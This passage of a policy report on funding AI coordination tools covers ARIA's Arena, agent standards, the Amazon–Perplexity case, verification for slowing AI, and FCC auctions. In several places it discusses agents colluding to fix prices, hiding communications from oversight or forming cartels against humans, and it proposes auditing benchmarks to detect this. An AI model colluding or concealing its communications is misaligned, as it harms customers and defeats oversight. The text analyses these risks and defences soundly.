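- The company Matta is working on trustworthy data from manufacturing.

Two theory teams have also started. Their questions include whether developers can build confidentiality into an AI model itself, and whether a model can learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA had hoped for three research centres and 4 to 12 other teams on this track, and is still taking applications.

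ARIA began with small grants. Its *Scaling Trust* page on discovery projects lists 14 short studies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and the leaders of three of them now lead or co-lead tooling projects. A funder with much less money could copy this approach, since it can learn a lot about a team from a three-month study before committing £1 million. But the approach gives people the funder already knows a head start.

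The programme could also help the wrong people. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography may let malicious actors or unaligned agents form cartels against humans. Its list of special abilities that agents could use includes hiding the true nature of their communications from oversight. Because most of the code will be open source, price-fixers can use it too. ARIA plans an oversight board for the Arena's challenges, a ban on uses that could lead to surveillance, and a delay before it publishes security flaws. These precautions are reasonable for a competition, but they do little to control what people do with the code afterwards.

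Public funding can also end up benefiting established companies and investors. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA gave more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. One company set up its British arm three weeks before its deal with ARIA began. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams and that its contracts protect the benefits to the country. These examples come from outside Scaling Trust, whose open-source rule should make it harder for one company to keep the results to itself. But a large platform could still make better use of the free code than anyone else.

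### What the Arena could show

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on the Arena describes a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building the Arena with ARIA.

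The Arena should open in early 2027, about half a year late. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page, the earlier plan was to launch in the third quarter of 2026. ARIA does not expect to invite bids for adoption work until mid-2027. This schedule is slow compared with the agent protocols, which went from launch to wide use in under two years.

The funding is substantial for a test. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers up to £10 million for building and running the Arena over three years. ARIA also plans to award £250,000 a quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season from an initial prize pool of £8 million. If a season lasts one quarter, as ARIA's roadmap suggests, the pool will last about six quarters.

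Each agent will receive one score for completing its task and another for obeying its security policy, such as not leaking data. The two scores could show whether an agent can bargain well and keep its user's limits secret while skilled people attack it. The quarterly results could also show whether agents do better when they choose from a list of approved methods, use software that checks proofs, or rely on training. If every agent leaks its user's limits, companies should hesitate to let agents bargain alone.

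However, these two scores don't measure harm to outsiders. If two sellers' agents secretly fix prices, they can complete their tasks and leak nothing. They would get full marks on both scores, and the contest would reward them for colluding well. The Arena's economy will have real products, so ARIA could add a third score for customers' losses.

The Arena also can't show whether companies will buy the winning design, because prizes take the place of customers. An agent that survives the Arena has passed a hard test, but it may face harder ones in use, because real attackers may have more to gain. For example, if a company spends £50 million a year with a supplier, the supplier could gain £500,000 by finding a flaw in the company's agent and raising its prices 1%. That is twice what ARIA sets aside each quarter for prizes other than the grand prize.

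### Government standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative helps industry develop agent standards and lead in international bodies, supports open-source protocols, and researches the security and identity of agents.

NIST began by asking for comments on agent security in January, with a March deadline, and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation until early April. As of April 2026 it had published no standard for agents. The identity paper is the most relevant to coordination technology because it covers how an agent can prove whom it acts for and how a log can link its actions to a person's permission. Such a log would help two companies settle a dispute, but would not by itself give a competition authority or a customer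 the right to read it.

NIST's standards are mostly voluntary for private companies, so they have an effect when buyers or regulators refer to them. They are therefore much more attractive to a funder who can bring along a large buyer than to one who can't. Standards can also take a long time to write. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to write standards for its AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

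Singapore moved faster, partly because its framework for AI agents is voluntary. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the framework in January 2026, advising companies to limit what agents can access and to decide which actions need a person's approval.

Incumbents have an advantage on standards committees because they can pay engineers to attend for years. Governments can also misuse the process. In 2006 NIST recommended a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency had promoted. Researchers soon showed that it could contain a back door, but NIST did not withdraw it until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion that it did. The same thing could happen to a standard for confidential verification, so rival states would want their own experts to help write it.

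### Developers' rules and buyers' contracts

AI developers can act much faster than any committee. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. If a developer trained its models to refuse to discuss prices with a competitor's agent, that behavior could reach thousands of products with the next release.

Outsiders have no vote on such rules, but they can offer evidence. Fish and colleagues showed that the wording of instructions affects the prices agents set, and a developer could turn a result like this into a rule within months. It could drop the rule just as quickly if customers left for a more compliant model. A developer that sells its own shopping agent has a further conflict of interest, because its rules could hinder competitors' agents.

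A large buyer can put a feature into a contract without persuading anyone else. Suppose a hospital group with 300 suppliers runs a one-year pilot of a mediator with sealed records. The vendor may build a special version for the hospital group and sell the ordinary one to everybody else, in which case the pilot will have changed very little. The funder should ask beforehand whether sealed records will be in the standard product and who will pay in the second year. It should also check the tender conditions, because a requirement for five years of similar contracts would prevent start-ups from bidding.

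### Whether a platform can keep out a user's agent

A loyal shopping agent is of little use if the largest shops can refuse to deal with it. Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have been fighting over this in American courts. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that AI agents don't look at advertisements.

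In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon. Perplexity appealed, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may lawfully enter online platforms.

The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The court concluded that the user accesses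 Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." But their ruling is fairly narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a finding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claims, not a final judgment. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service.

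Amazon asked for another hearing, but on 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, saying that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the court. It also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Even a helpful ruling may therefore not give an agent access to a platform, because the platform can still block it.

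On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, in the latest ruling, a judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. After 13 months, the court had decided only which claims Amazon could pursue.

A user-side agent's legal position may depend on where it runs. The August ruling assumed that only the user's computer contacts Amazon. Kapoor and colleagues' agent advocates could run in a private cloud, and the ruling's reasoning would not cover an agent whose cloud server contacts the shop directly. Builders who want access to platforms therefore have a legal reason to keep the browser on the user's device, even if a cloud version would be cheaper or more convenient.

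The case also shows how an outsider can influence a court with modest resources. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organisations. Rijo reports that the opinion drew on this brief for its clearest account of how the Assistant works. The brief may not have decided the outcome, since the court found its description consistent with what both companies had said. But explaining the technology to three judges takes far fewer resources than building an agent, and it may have helped protect every similar agent. However, this approach depends on someone else's lawsuit, and the outsider can't choose the question before the court.

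### Regulators' guidance on agents

Regulators can act faster than legislators when the law already covers agents. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers. A business is responsible for its agent's conduct as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to be open about using agents, set them up to follow consumer law, monitor them and fix problems quickly.

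The guidance creates no new duties, but it has some force because the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance also gives businesses a reason to keep records, since agents are hard to monitor without them. A funder who wants reliable logs for consumer services may find that the CMA has already created much of the demand.

It does much less for negotiations between companies. Consumer law mostly does not apply when a manufacturer's agent bargains with a supplier's, and a business can monitor its own agent without letting anyone else see the logs. Guidance can also favour incumbents, which already employ lawyers who can help them follow it. The CMA could reduce this advantage by publishing examples of acceptable records for small companies to copy.

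### Spending £1 million on auditable negotiation agents

Suppose a British foundation has £1 million and wants companies to use negotiating agents that outsiders can audit. Here, auditing means that a competition authority with proper permission could reconstruct who instructed each agent, what the agents offered and what they agreed. The table compares three ways of spending all the money. The budgets are rough judgements.

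| | Reference version | Benchmark | Standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice affected | Whether the mediator keeps a sealed record by default | Whether makers compete on how well an auditor can reconstruct a deal | Whether all records share a format and a defined right of access |
| What £1 million buys | Five engineers for a year, a security review and some maintenance | A set of test negotiations, paid auditors and two or three years of results | Two specialists for three years, testing software and travel for consumer groups |
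| Route to adoption | A large buyer asks its suppliers to use it | Buyers ask for the score in their tenders | Regulators, buyers or protocol maintainers refer to the standard |
| First sign of failure | Six months after release, no outside company has used it in a real negotiation, or those that do turn off the record | Makers advertise their bargaining scores and leave out the audit score | A draft makes outside access optional |

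The foundation should spend little on making records tamper-proof, because its money can do more for outsiders' right to see them. Companies already want tamper-proof records, and ARIA's tooling track covers logging and auditing. The foundation's whole budget is about 2% of ARIA's, so duplicating those tools would add little.

It also needs to know whether the records would help anyone catch price-fixers. A benchmark could include 400 negotiations between AI agents, with secret instructions to fix prices in half of them. Auditors would try to identify the price-fixers from the records alone. They might, for example, catch 90% of the price-fixers and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest agents.

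That result would look good, but price-fixing is probably much rarer in practice. If it occurs in 1% of 10,000 real deals, the same auditors would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. Only about 15% of the flagged deals would involve price-fixing. An authority could still use the records to decide where to look more closely, but it would need other evidence before it accused anyone. The benchmark should therefore report false alarms as prominently as successes.

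The foundation could sensibly spend about £300,000 on the benchmark first, because it tests the foundation's own assumption before anyone builds the records into a product. The foundation could also offer the benchmark to the Arena, where it would fill the gap in the scoring. ARIA has published an initial specification and wants feedback, and its request for proposals invites people with ideas for challenges or benchmarks to get in touch. Adding a score will be easier before the Arena opens than after teams have built their agents around the existing two scores.

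If the results are good, about £500,000 could pay for a reference version, but only once a large buyer has agreed in writing to try it with, say, 20 suppliers. The remaining £200,000 could pay for a specialist to take the results to NIST's work on agent identity and to the maintainers of the main agent protocols. Standards work alone would be a poor use of the whole budget, because the foundation would be asking a committee to require records that nobody had shown to be useful. If the auditors can't find the price-fixers even with complete records, the foundation should keep the other £700,000.

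## Deciding what to speed up and what to hold back

Funding a tool usually changes when it arrives, and whether an earlier arrival helps depends on what else exists by then. Suppose a mediator that suits price-fixers comes out in month 20 and software that detects price-fixing in month 26. Cartels then have six months with little risk of detection. A funder could close the gap by getting the detector released six months sooner or by persuading the mediator's builder to wait six months. Delaying both by a year would not change the gap.

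This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned it into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend advancing safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does; and substitutes, which provide similar benefits at lower risk. If the risky technology is a confidential mediator, a sealed record would be a safety technology, the detector would be a defensive technology, and an open facilitator would be a substitute.

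A funder who accepts the principle still needs to know how much their money can speed up or delay a technology, and how much a change of a few months would matter.

### How much time a funder can gain

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives the main argument that funders can get useful AI applications built sooner. They find it hard to imagine speeding up an important application by decades, because companies will build most of the valuable ones fairly soon after they become possible. They think the gain may be only weeks or a few months for applications that are obviously profitable or fashionable, but could be many months or even years for those that pay poorly, are hard to envision or face some other obstacle.

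They expect some gain because money and talent keep flowing into AI, which suggests that good opportunities still outnumber the people working on them. This is plausible, but the ranges are judgements, and the essay includes no measurements of past cases. Dafoe's guess that safety researchers brought reinforcement learning from human feedback forward by about two years fits these ranges but is no better supported.

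The essay suggests several ways to gain time. A funder can collect specialised data and define how to score a task. For an AI auditor, this might mean a set of genuine and forged company records. Engineers can build better software around an existing model, and people who control computing power can reserve some of it for useful applications. For some tools, the obstacle has little to do with AI, and a better interface or a trusted brand would help more.

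Getting a tool even slightly earlier may matter when AI is changing quickly. In a podcast about the essay, Vaintrob imagined a set of treaty-negotiation tools whose next big improvement was a month away, and said that getting it a month earlier could be huge. The order of arrival can matter even more. If a protective tool would arrive a month after the danger it counters, speeding it up by two months would put it in place before the danger arrives.

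### What cancels the gain

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains how such efforts can fail to make a difference, for example by replacing work that companies would otherwise have done. If a foundation pays for a procurement agent, start-ups that would have built one may work on something else, leaving buyers two years later with the same choice of agents as without the grant. Vaintrob's interviewer raised this doubt about cybersecurity, where he expected AI companies to spend billions anyway. It applies equally to negotiating agents for companies like Walmart.

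Later automation can also make early work easy to repeat. Vaintrob compares this to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way. If a grant funds five engineers to spend a year connecting a mediator to 200 procurement systems, and two years later AI agents can do the same job in a week, the grant has paid for at most two years' use of the connections.

New models can also make the work irrelevant. Deep learning did this to an earlier generation of translation software. Instructions that engineers carefully tuned for one model may be useless with the next.

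Forethought replies that a temporary gain can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time. An early gain may also compound, for example when a working tool produces data that helps to build a better one. The market may take a year or two to catch up, and it displaces less of the work on tools that make little money. A funder can also choose work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work with people, or work that stays useful when models change, such as building a good dataset.

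Each of these replies is reasonable, but they are hard to combine. Forethought advises aiming for near-term gains because the near future is easier to predict. Yet the work that is slowest to automate, such as winning the trust of judges or getting legal access to an institution's records, often takes years to produce results. Vaintrob herself expects people to regret starting late on slow-moving institutions and legal restrictions, because a finished AI negotiator is useless if nobody is allowed to use it. For coordination tools, a funder should probably accept the longer wait, since consent, law and trust hold back most of them more than software does.

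### Speeding up alone and slowing down together

Forethought prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones. Anyone can build a useful tool without permission, but if one developer abandons a dangerous tool, another may take over the market. Speeding things up also provokes less opposition. Vaintrob's interviewer gave the example of factory farming, where campaigners for a ban need broad agreement but a company can develop cheap alternatives to meat on its own.

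A funder acting alone can speed up research on coordination tools, but not their adoption. A team can build an AI arbitrator by itself, but both parties to a dispute must agree to use it, and that requirement has already slowed adoption of the American Arbitration Association's tool. A verification system needs even more cooperation, since the party under inspection has to open its computers or offices to inspectors.

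The freedom to act alone also carries a risk, which Vaintrob acknowledges by mentioning the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If ten teams could each release a harmful monitoring tool, and each independently had a 5% chance of misjudging it as safe, the chance that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that is alone in wanting to release something should therefore ask why the others held back.

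Slowing down doesn't always require agreement. AI laboratories paused some training on their own in 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States might not need a deal with China to slow its own AI companies. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would also have less to learn from. By the same reasoning, the leading maker of mediators could delay its imitators by withholding a dangerous feature, but a small start-up with capable rivals could not.

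### Whether the work hastens AI in general

Some people who worry about advanced AI would object to any project that might bring it sooner. Forethought considers automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress. It thinks negotiation tools could affect the pace only by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, which would speed AI up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. It expects the net effect to be very small.

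That seems right for an arbitration service built on a model already on sale, but it is less clear for benchmarks and training data. Forethought recommends benchmarks partly because they let developers improve a system automatically, and a developer could use a negotiation benchmark to train models that bluff and manipulate better. A funder could reduce this risk by keeping the test cases private and by measuring what an agent leaks or conceals as well as what it wins.

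If a project would noticeably speed up AI, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the application earlier with the benefit of the extra time to prepare without it. People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is will reach different conclusions. For most coordination tools, though, the risk that cartels or plotters use them deserves more attention from funders than the risk of speeding up AI.

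### What six months are worth

Suppose a verification tool is due in month 30, and a grant would bring it forward to month 24. Two governments will hold a negotiation that can succeed only if the tool is ready. The negotiation is equally likely to happen at any time from month 12 to month 48, so the grant would raise the chance that the tool is ready in time from 50% to about 67%.

The grant changes the outcome only if the negotiation falls between months 24 and 30, because the tool would be ready at month 24 with the grant and at month 30 without it. The chance of that is 6/36, or about 17%. Letting the governments wait a few months for the tool doesn't change this figure, because it moves both ends of the six-month window by the same amount.

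Several things reduce the value. The figures in this table are invented, and each row includes the reductions above it.

| What goes wrong | Assumption | Value, as a share of one successful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The grant gains six months | 16.7% |
| Displacement | Other builders would have gained three of those months anyway | 8.3% |
| Failure | Half of such projects gain no time | 4.2% |
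| Premature release | One early tool in five has a serious flaw, and a bad agreement does as much harm as a good one does good | 2.5% |

The last row multiplies 4.2% by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), which gives about 2.5%. At 2.5%, a grant of £2 million is worthwhile only if the agreement is worth at least £80 million. A treaty that prevents a dangerous race between two countries would easily be worth that much, but few contracts to supply hotel rooms would be.

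Premature release is the most serious problem because it can make the expected value negative. With a 20% chance of a bad agreement, the expected harm cancels the expected benefit if a bad agreement does four times as much harm as a good one does good (0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0). If the harm is any greater, the funder should prefer the later date.

The calculation also shows that a grant can speed up the wrong tool. A system that rival states would trust with their security will probably take at least six years. Bringing it forward from month 72 to month 66 would not help a negotiation that will be over by month 48. A simpler tool that inspectors could use within two or three years might help much more.

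The example assumes that the tool doesn't affect when the negotiation happens, but governments may be more willing to negotiate once they know that checking is possible. In that case, an early prototype could bring the negotiation forward, and 17% would be too low. The figure would be too high if governments that failed to agree in month 26 could try again in month 31, because the grant would then have saved them only five months.

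### Earlier work without earlier release

A funder can often gain time without releasing a tool before it is safe. Suppose the 30 months consist of 18 months of building and 12 months in which hostile experts attack the result. The team could finish by month 24 if it halved the testing, but the flaw rate would probably rise. The plan that deserves a grant would meet the same date by paying the experts to start attacking completed parts while engineers build the rest.

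Non-binding trials are another way to start early. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary arbitration, with only the human decision taking effect. The results would show how often the AI gets a case wrong, but a funder would need results from many cases. If the AI makes no serious mistakes in 60 cases, that is good evidence only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without a serious mistake.

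Security matters most for tools that hold secrets, because a leak can't be undone, while broad access matters most for tools that one side can use against another. If a large buyer gets a good negotiating agent two years before its suppliers do, an early release may mostly move money from the suppliers to the buyer. The builder could offer both sides a version on the same day, even if this delays the launch. Unequal access is less of a problem for verification, since both parties have to take part, although a rich country may still understand the system's weaknesses better than a poor one.

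### Honest delegates among people who don't use them

The objection that honest AI delegates will lose to people who exaggerate is most serious at launch, when few people have a delegate. The reader who raised it against Forethought's 2026 essay saw three possible outcomes: everyone adopts delegates, nobody does, or owners make them deceive too. The reader also doubted that most people want a fair deal, since many want one that favours them. Cotton-Barratt answered that general honesty would be a good goal but need not be the starting point.

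The travel packages show why it matters that an honest delegate can still withhold information. A deal is worth $90, and two open delegates, which state their limits, get $45 each. Suppose that someone who exaggerates gets $65 when dealing with an open delegate, which gets $25, and that two exaggerators fail to agree half the time, so each averages $22.50. Where nearly everyone uses an open delegate, anyone who switches to exaggerating gains about $20 a deal, so openness with everybody won't last.

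Suppose a delegate states its limit only to others that can prove they are honest. With everyone else it averages $22.50, the same as an exaggerator. If a share h of the people it meets use honest delegates, it earns an average of 45h + 22.5(1 − h), which is 22.5h more than its owner would get without it. If the delegate costs $5 a deal, it is worth having once h is above about 22%. More people have a reason to join above that share, while owners give up on their delegates below it.

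This favours launching in a group whose members mostly deal with each other. If every member of a trade association joins, and they do 60% of their business with each other, they pass the threshold on the first day, whereas the same number of users scattered among millions of strangers would not. The group can be small at first, but everyone in it needs access, including those who can't pay.

The model depends on reliable proof of identity, so a system that provides it should be working before any large launch. Delegates also need protection against people who agree and then back out. A deposit held in escrow may be enough.

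### Whether the demand for verification came before the tools

In 2026 many people inside AI companies asked for tools that would make an agreement to slow down possible. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

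The open letter from frontier lab employees had more than 1,200 signatures within days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article explains that every laboratory thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone. Verification should be most valuable in this situation, but signing a letter is much easier than letting inspectors in. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks governments to prepare ways to coordinate, not to change the pace of development now.

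Governments have asked for much less. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By November the plans included sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods or sending an alert doesn't require either side to prove anything to the other.

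Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Verifying a promise like this would be useful but exceptionally hard, because a log can show that an officer pressed a button but not whether the officer thought about it first.

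Relations between the two countries could also worsen. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips the same week as the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts about how long the détente will last. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The tools are not ready either. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on them as a small group. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record how they use every hour of computing on their AI chips. In their example, research that makes models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing normally and 20% during a slowdown. They think the basic version of this accounting is too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about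 6% of all computing. A company that reports using 20% for this research could then be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reports. This accuracy might be enough for a modest slowdown, but probably not for a ban.

Governments could reach an agreement without these tools, but they would have to give up more. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres start up again. On this view, the tools would still be valuable if they arrived after the treaty, because useful services would stay offline until then. The 17% in the example reflects only whether a tool arrives before the negotiation, so it leaves out this benefit.

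Changing which chips are made may also reduce the need for verification. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October proposal by more than two dozen researchers to stop making AI chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Inspectors would have less to check inside each new data centre, but would still have to watch chip factories and the training chips already in use. According to Nautilus, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the two countries to lead a halt to dangerous AI development, and they make verification a key part of their plan because the parties don't trust each other.

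The firmest demand for coordination technologies is domestic. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026. The accord is voluntary, and the auditors can start with ordinary methods. But they will soon need reliable records of what the companies' systems do, and they are plausible first customers for confidential auditing tools.

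Researchers and AI company employees wanted verification before the tools existed, but the two governments had not yet agreed to limits that would require it. Funders who wait for the governments to ask will probably start too late, because secure hardware and accounting rules take years to develop. But tools built only for a treaty may never be used. Funders can avoid much of both risks by supporting tools that company auditors can use in 2027 and that inspectors could later adapt.

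### Which parts to speed up

Most coordination tools have some parts a funder should speed up and others it should hold back. The choices in this table are judgements.

| Tool | Speed up | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating agents | Versions for small suppliers and others who cannot pay | Subsidies for large buyers, which already pay |
| Honest delegates | Proof of identity; launches in groups that trade with each other | Launches among strangers before that proof works |
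| Confidential verification | Computing records, tests with forged evidence, attacks on hardware | Use in agreements where one missed violation would be disastrous |
| Commitment tools | Escrow and other ways to guarantee payment or delivery | Proof that an agent will carry out a threat |
| Confidential channels | Sealed records | Tools that check the loyalty of a secret group's members |

Commitment tools need particular care. Forethought's 2025 essay warns that they could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or bind humanity to choices it makes before it is wise enough. A builder can reduce the first danger by supporting only promises to do something the other party has asked for, such as delivering goods or releasing a payment. To reduce the second, commitments need an expiry date or a way for the parties to end them together.

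Holding something back is easiest before anyone has built it. A funder can decline a grant, and a builder can leave out a feature or keep the code private. If several other teams are close to releasing the same thing, holding back one project delays it only slightly, and a funder would do more good by paying for a defence against it.

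## Testing whether early engagement made a difference

If most AI mediators keep sealed records in 2030, the people who campaigned for them will probably claim the credit. They may deserve it, but large buyers might have demanded the records anyway. Four tests help to tell which explanation is right:

1. A rival design was viable. Someone could have built and sold mediators without sealed records.
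2. The effort came before the choice. A report that appears after the main makers have settled on sealed records can't have caused their decision.
3. Records link the effort to the choice. Good examples are a draft that changed after a particular comment, or a decision-maker's dated explanation. A resemblance between a proposal and the final design is weaker evidence, because several groups often reach the same design independently.
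4. The effect lasted. The feature still works after the project's money has run out.

Even an effort that passes all four may deserve only part of the credit. Suppose sealed records had a 60% chance of becoming standard without the project and a 75% chance with it. If they do become standard, the chance that the project made the difference is (75 − 60)/75, or 20%, assuming the project could only help.

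### How economists shaped American spectrum auctions

In 1993 the US Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, to start auctioning licences for mobile services by July 1994. The FCC had never held an auction. It had first awarded licences through hearings on who deserved them, and later by lottery, which rewarded speculators with no plans to run a phone company. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, recalls that the phone companies had no fixed position on auction rules, so the FCC economist in charge, Evan Kwerel, had unusual freedom to compare designs.

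The FCC initially planned, in September 1993, to collect sealed bids for nationwide rights and then auction the regions one at a time. The regional bidders would win if their bids totalled more than the best national bid. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, Stanford economists advising the phone company Pacific Bell, proposed selling all the licences at once instead. Preston McAfee of the University of Texas independently proposed something similar. The FCC chose this format, the simultaneous ascending auction, on 8 March 1994, according to Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses*.

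In each round of the auction, companies submit sealed bids for as many licences as they want. The FCC then publishes the highest bid for each licence and sets a minimum for the next round, typically 5% or 10% higher. All the licences stay open until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. A company that wants matching licences for Northern and Southern California can therefore see both prices before it commits to either, and can switch to another frequency band if one gets too expensive.

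Milgrom devised an activity rule that discourages companies from waiting to see what others do. For example, a company that has been bidding for ten licences can't start bidding for eleven late in the auction. McAfee's version had no such rule and closed each licence separately once bidding on it stopped.

Pacific Bell paid for an experiment in which Caltech students bid under the FCC's original rules and under the simultaneous rules. The experimenters chose what each licence was worth to each bidder, so they knew who ought to win. When the regional bidders valued the licences more, the national bidder still won 53% of the time under the original rules, but never under the simultaneous rules. When the national bidder had the highest value, it won slightly less often under the simultaneous rules (88% of the time instead of 92%). Pacific Bell had an interest in the result, because it wanted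 regional licences and the original rules favoured national bidders. But the gap between 53% and zero is large, and the FCC's staff also endorsed the new design.

The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences in five days for $617 million, as Peter Cramton reports in *Money Out of Thin Air* (1995). The sale showed that companies could handle the rules, but not that another kind of auction would have raised less.

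The case does well on all four tests. The FCC's original plan was a viable rival, and the economists made their proposals before the decision. The evidence linking the proposals to the decision is unusually good, because the FCC had to take public comments and Kwerel, in *Foreword by Evan Kwerel* (2012), credits Milgrom with enormous influence. The design has also lasted. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom describe it as a common way to allocate spectrum since 1994, and the Technology Policy Institute counts 107 FCC spectrum auctions, which raised more than $200 billion in total.

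Dividing the credit is harder. McAfee had a similar idea, so the FCC might well have adopted a simultaneous auction without Milgrom and Wilson, though perhaps not the activity rule. Economists as a group clearly made a bigger difference than any one of them. Kwerel also played a large part. After winning the Nobel Prize with Wilson in 2020, Milgrom wrote that it would have been appropriate for Kwerel to share it.

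The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* argues that the FCC needed in-house expertise to seek and interpret outside advice. A funder who wants to influence a competition authority's rules on AI mediators might therefore achieve more by paying for an economist inside the authority than for another outside report.

### How bidders used the auction to signal

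The published bids that helped companies find sensible combinations of licences also let them send each other messages. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Companies bid in whole dollars, and each local market had a number of up to three digits. A company bidding hundreds of thousands of dollars could therefore end its bid with a market number at almost no extra cost.

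In one case, the phone companies USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the highest bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. USWest had shown no recent interest in Waterloo, but it then bid $313,378 there. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its old bid to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's markets, Marshalltown. McLeod then stopped bidding on Rochester, and USWest won it.

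Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of such retaliation, 23 of them with market numbers in the bids. Only six of the 153 bidders did this regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the two blocks of licences open to companies of any size, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34.

The companies that signalled may also have been better at choosing what to buy, which could explain the price difference. Companies did not pay appreciably less for the licences they won after retaliating. But companies retaliate where competition is fierce, and fierce competition tends to raise prices. The threat of retaliation can also lower prices elsewhere without anyone carrying it out. Cramton and Schwartz therefore think the indirect losses may have been large. They stress that their evidence about what bidders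 intended is circumstantial.

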